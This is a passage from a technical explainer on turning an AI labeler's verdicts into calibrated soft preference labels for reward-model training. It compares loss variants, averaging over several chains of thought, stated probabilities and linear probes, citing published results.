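At the same gap, a pair with a strength of 3 has three times the gradient of a pair with a strength of 1, but neither has a finite best gap. The researchers report that in earlier work this loss did better than both the plain loss and a loss with a margin, −ln σ(Δ − m), which requires a wider gap for stronger preferences. Their best reward models beat earlier ones by about 10 points on two benchmarks, but they also used new data and a newer base model, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone.

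Strength in this dataset also differs from the share of people who prefer a response. Everyone might agree that one answer is slightly better, which gives a strength of 1 and a share near 100 percent. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most on each pair, then dropped pairs where even those differed by more than 2 points. They also left out ties during training. Many contested comparisons would therefore never have reached the reward model.

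Different groups of raters may also use the scale differently. Ratings from one annotation company clustered around −2 and 2, while those from another, which rated the multilingual pairs, clustered around 0. The researchers suggest that differences in rater training or prompt difficulty could explain this.

The token probability after a chain of thought can't replace such a rating, because it is near 1 whether the preference is slight or strong. An AI labeler could instead write a rating such as "slightly better", which would record a slight preference even if the labeler chose it with near-certainty. The dataset contains only human ratings, so it offers no evidence on how well this works.

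An adaptive margin needs only the order of the two responses. *ChARM* (2025) is a paper on chatbots that play characters, unrelated to the similarly named *CHARM*, which corrected reward models with Chatbot Arena scores. Its reward model keeps the ability to generate text, and its loss is

loss = −ln σ(Δ − M)

where M is the log-probability that the model assigns to the preferred response minus the log-probability of the rejected one. If the model already finds the preferred response more likely, M is positive and the loss demands a wider gap. If M is −1, the slope at a gap of zero has a size of 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the pair has less influence.

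The researchers trained reward models on about 4,600 expert-labeled pairs for how attractive a character's replies were and 4,900 for how well the replies fit the character. They tested the models on separate pairs, some with characters from the training data and some with new ones. Agreement with human choices rose from 55.1 percent with the plain Bradley–Terry loss to 66.4 percent for attractiveness, and from 56.5 to 68.6 percent for fit. These gains came from training that included a small extra loss to preserve the model's ability to write text. Without it, agreement was 61.5 percent for attractiveness and 65.0 percent for fit. The headline gain of 13 points also includes training on additional pairs that the reward model selected itself.

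A reasoning labeler can supply the clear order this method needs. But M measures only how likely each text is under the reward model, which may have little to do with how people's preferences split. On the painkiller question, the margin might even strengthen the pull toward B if the model gives direct answers a higher probability. As written, the formula for M adds up log-probabilities over all the words, so M also depends on the lengths of the responses.

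### Bounding the score

The reward model's design can also limit the gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings and is trained to raise the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. The paper's analysis shows that training still pushes the two responses toward opposite ends of the scale, but the gap can't exceed the scale's length. With saturated labels, contested and clear pairs can still end up with equally wide gaps.

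The table compares the methods that change the target or the loss. For geometric averaging, it lists the factor 2p − 1 instead of a new target.

| Method | Formula | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.99 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 clamp | min(0.6, max(0.4, t)) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Bai and colleagues report better behavior, without figures |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.4 | (1 − 2ε)t + ε | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.598 | Matches the clamp on saturated labels; no separate test |
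| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | (1 − 2ε)t + ε | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 | *GRAM*: 1.5 points more on RewardBench |
| Temperature, T = 2.5 | σ(logit(t)/T) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.86 | Improved calibration on questions with answers; no test on reward models |
| Temperature, T = 17 | σ(logit(t)/T) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | None |
| Geometric averaging | −ln σ((2p − 1)Δ) | Factor 0.10 | Factor 0.30 | Factor 0.98 | 1.4 to 2.7 points more wins than the binary loss |
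| Scaled Bradley–Terry | −m ln σ(Δ) | Uses a separate rating m | Same | Same | Reported to beat the plain and margin losses |
| Adaptive margin | −ln σ(Δ − M) | Uses only the order | Same | Same | *ChARM*: 11 to 12 points more agreement with people, including the extra loss |

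## Ways to get a real probability from a labeler that reasons

Since rescaling can't separate contested comparisons from clear ones, a developer needs more evidence about each pair. The developer can run the labeler several times and average its verdicts, ask it to write down a probability, or train a small model that estimates from the labeler's internal activations how likely its verdict is to be right.

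### Averaging over several chains

The developer samples K chains of thought for one comparison, reads the probability of "(B)" after each, and uses the average as the soft label. This estimates the marginal verdict probability. If p is the share of the labeler's chains that favor B and every chain ends near 0 or 1, the standard error of the average is about

√(p(1 − p)/K)

The error is largest at p = 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many chains. The table shows the error at p = 0.5, then what happens on the painkiller question if 60 percent of chains favor B. The last column gives the number of chains needed for the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI.

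| Chains per comparison | Standard error at p = 0.5 | All chains agree | Average favors A | Chains for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Always | 40% | 182,831 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% | 32% | 914,155 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.03% | 14% | 2,925,296 |

Five chains still give a crude label, with only six likely values from 0.01 to 0.99, but they limit the damage from memorization. If a reward model memorized many comparisons like the painkiller one, its average score gap would be 0.60 with five-chain labels and 0.92 with single-chain labels. The correct gap is 0.41.

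If the reward model doesn't memorize, it may be better to use the extra chains to label new pairs. Bai and colleagues had another 491,142 provocative prompts, which they generated for the reinforcement learning stage. Labeling one pair for each new and original prompt, with one chain per pair, would have taken about 674,000 chains, fewer than sampling five chains for each original pair.

A developer can also vary the number of chains. Landesberg had a judge score four responses to each of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per response instead of using one raised the judge's accuracy at picking the best response from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. In a simulation on the same data, an adaptive rule rescored only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close. It reached 51.0 percent with 7.7 queries per prompt, compared with 20 for scoring every response five times.

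For preference labels, a similar rule would sample three chains, stop if they agree, and otherwise continue to 16. This would take about 3.8 chains on average when 98 percent of chains favor B and 12.4 when 60 percent do. But in 28 percent of the 60/40 comparisons, the first three chains would agree and the label would still be saturated.

Averaging over chains changes nothing when they all agree, so it can't remove a bias they share. Sampling more chains only gives a more precise estimate of how often the labeler picks each answer, which may be far from how people's preferences split.

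### Tests of averaging

Bai and colleagues tested labelers on 438 comparisons. They had written 221 of these for an earlier paper, but models could by then pick the better response in well over 90 percent of them, so they wrote 217 harder ones. The new ones were mostly subtle tests of harmlessness, including some in which an evasive answer should lose to a harmless and helpful one. Reasoning helped the larger labelers, and averaging five chains improved accuracy a little further, but the researchers measured only accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the averages were well calibrated.

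Lee and colleagues got the opposite result from averaging. They first tested a single written rationale. The table shows how often the labeler agreed with human choices.

| Prompt, without solved examples | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with rationale | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with rationale | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

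The rationale helped by at most 1.4 points. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 or 0.8 points. On harmless dialogue, the best prompt, which had two solved examples and no rationale, reached 72.1 percent.

They then sampled several rationales per summary pair and averaged the probabilities. The sampling temperature controls how often the labeler picks a word other than the most likely one, which it never does at a temperature of zero.

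| Rationales per order | Temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature produces worse rationales. In one of their examples, a rationale sampled at a temperature of 1.0 credited the second summary with mentioning that some kittens had Giardia, though only the first did. The table has no result for a single rationale sampled at a temperature above zero, so we can't separate the effects of averaging and temperature.

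Averaging over four rationales gave agreement with people within 0.4 points of averaging over 16. If many verdicts had depended on which rationale the labeler wrote, 16 should have done noticeably better. So the labeler's disagreements with people were probably consistent across rationales, and averaging can't fix those.

The test was also poorly suited to measuring the main benefit of averaging, because it rounded every label to 0 or 1 and used only summary pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident. It is good evidence that averaging sampled rationales doesn't produce more accurate verdicts than using the single most likely rationale, but it provides little evidence about whether the averages match the split on contested comparisons.

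Averaging over rationales can also make AI labels cost more than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would label a summary pair in both orders for $0.06 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human worker. With 16 rationales per order, the same calculation gives $0.91. Most of that is the cost of processing the 830-token prompt 32 times. If the developer paid for the prompt only once per order, the cost would be about $0.17.

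Some reward models write several critiques of a response and combine the resulting scores. This moves the averaging from the labels to the reward model, which has to repeat it for every response the policy writes during reinforcement learning.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured how well calibrated vote shares are, which Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did not do. Its judges reasoned before answering and judged each comparison ten times. On pairs labeled with human preferences, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223 for Llama 70B and 0.065 for Qwen 32B. Llama agreed with the human choice on about 66 percent of these pairs, so its average vote share must have been close to 88 percent if it was overconfident at every level.

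On JudgeBench, Qwen's vote shares were too low for its 80 percent accuracy because its votes split too often. The difference in formats may explain part of the contrast with Llama. Llama named a winner, while Qwen gave each response a score with up to one decimal place, and the higher score won. Close scores can easily change order between runs.

For most of the judges, calibration was worst at temperature zero, where every run gives the same chain, and best at 0.7. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose. The temperature that best reveals a labeler's uncertainty may therefore make its labels somewhat less accurate.

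Vote shares that are too extreme are easier to correct than saturated token probabilities because they still vary from pair to pair. A developer could add half a vote to each side, which turns a 10–0 vote into 10.5/11, or 0.95, and then apply temperature scaling. With T = 2, the label would be 0.82 for a 10–0 vote and 0.59 for a 7–3 vote. The developer would need some human votes to choose T.

### Asking for a probability in words

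The labeler can also write out a probability. Landesberg found these written probabilities more reliable than token probabilities on the same 490 response pairs. The table shows the results for the question "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?"

| Stated probability of A | Average in the group | Share of pairs where A was better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
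| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The average gaps, 0.12 here and 0.27 for token probabilities, weight the five groups equally. Weighting by the number of verdicts would probably raise the average for token probabilities, because most of those probabilities fell in the top and bottom groups, where the gaps were 0.37 and 0.29.

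The difference is large when converted to reward scores. In the top group, the stated probability corresponds to a score gap of about 2.0, while the observed win rate corresponds to 1.2. The average token probability of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.9, while the win rate of 0.61 corresponds to 0.45.

In this test, asking the judge for a number worked better than reading the probability of an immediate verdict, but the test didn't cover a labeler that writes a chain of thought. Neither prompt let the judge write out its reasoning, and the one for stated probabilities asked for a single number "with no explanation". Landesberg doesn't name the judge. The other experiments in the same part of the paper used GPT-5, and if this one did too, the judge may have reasoned privately before answering.

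Radharapu and colleagues had judges reason, give a verdict, and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt told the judges to voice any doubts while reasoning. For six Llama and Qwen judges, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence on human preference pairs was between 0.12 and 0.20, and the judges were generally overconfident. A judge can therefore still give a graded confidence after reasoning, but a developer should check it against human choices before using it as a label.

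The wording of the question matters too. A labeler that correctly estimates that 60 percent of people prefer B might still give a probability of 0.9 that B is better, if it takes "better" to mean "preferred by most people". The reward model should be trained on the 0.6. Asking what share of people would prefer B gets closer to that number. Ni and colleagues found that shares stated this way were nearly always closer to the human split than shares counted from ten sampled answers.

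Stated shares can also be averaged over several chains. If they vary from chain to chain with a standard deviation of 0.15, one stated share is as precise as the average of about 11 saturated verdicts at p = 0.5. Averaging does not remove any error that the stated shares have in common.

### Reading the labeler's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small model that predicts something from these numbers by multiplying each one by a learned weight and adding up the results. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right:

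1. The judge reasons about a pair of responses and gives its verdict.
2. The researchers record the activations of one layer at the last token.
3. The probe turns them into a number, which the researchers limit to between 0 and 1.
4. Training minimizes the squared difference between this number and the true outcome, which is 1 if the verdict matched the accepted label and 0 if it didn't.

Each probe was trained on 4,000 examples, half of them human preferences and half questions with correct answers. Training did not change the judge. Probes on the middle layers worked best.

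The table compares the ECE of the three methods for two of the judges. RewardBench and JudgeBench were not in the training data. The vote share comes from ten runs, and the other two methods need one each.

| Test pairs | Judge | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Llama 70B | 66.0% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Human preferences | Qwen 32B | 67.2% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
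| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 64.4% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 79.7% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 89.0% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 93.8% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe had the lowest error in three of the four rows for human preferences and JudgeBench, and was close to the vote share in the fourth. It did worst on RewardBench, where the judges were right about 90 percent of the time. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' caution, and argue that caution is useful where mistakes have serious consequences.

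Alternatively, the probes may have partly learned the judges' average accuracy on pairs like those in training. A probe that always gave 0.66 would look well calibrated for Llama on the human preference pairs but much too cautious on RewardBench. It also could not identify contested comparisons.

JudgeBench results on separating right verdicts from wrong ones support this reading for Llama. The probe scored a randomly chosen right verdict from Llama 70B above a randomly chosen wrong one 58 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Stated confidence and a measure of disagreement among sampled answers also reached 58 percent. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 71 percent for the probe, 69 for stated confidence and 66 for disagreement. A score based on the maximum token probability reached 51 percent for both judges, so it carried almost no information about which verdicts were right.

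So the probe's main advantage over the stated confidence seems to be a better scale. It learned that scale from 4,000 labeled examples, while the stated confidences and vote shares were not rescaled before the comparison. Rescaling them on the same examples might close much of the gap.

The probe's output could be used directly as a soft label for a reward model. If the labeler picks B on the painkiller question and the probe gives 0.62, the target for B is 0.62. If the probe gives 0.40, the target favors A, even though the labeler picked B. A probe trained on individual people's votes would learn to estimate how often people agree with the labeler. If the activations contain signs of a consistent bias, the probe could therefore correct it, which averaging can't do.

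A probe adds almost no compute per label, since it needs only one chain and one layer's activations. The developer needs access to those activations, which rules out labelers available only through an ordinary commercial interface. Radharapu and colleagues add that a probe needs accepted labels to train on, and that a change to the judge may require a new probe. Constitutional AI was designed to avoid human harm labels, which a probe for harmlessness would have needed.

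### Cost, bias and use in training

| Method | Cost per label | Detects verdicts that vary between chains | Detects settled bias | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of K chains | K chains | Yes | No | None, or some to correct the scale |
| Stated probability | One chain and a few more tokens | Partly | Only if the labeler can predict how people differ from its own view | None, or some to correct the scale |
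| Linear probe | One chain and a small calculation | Partly | Possibly, if trained on the right people's votes | About 4,000 in the test |

Bai et al. and Lee et al. measured only how averaging affects the accuracy of the verdicts. Landesberg did no training, and Radharapu et al. report only calibration, though they suggest giving uncertain judgments less weight in training. None of these researchers trained a reward model on the graded labels that these methods produce.

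In the closest experiment, Lee and colleagues used no reward model. During reinforcement learning, a small PaLM 2 labeler rated each response from 1 to 10 without writing a rationale, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by token probabilities. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from a labeler of the same size. The researchers suggest two reasons: the reward came straight from the labeler, and it didn't become outdated as the policy changed. Graded ratings may also have helped, but the experiment didn't compare them with hard ratings.
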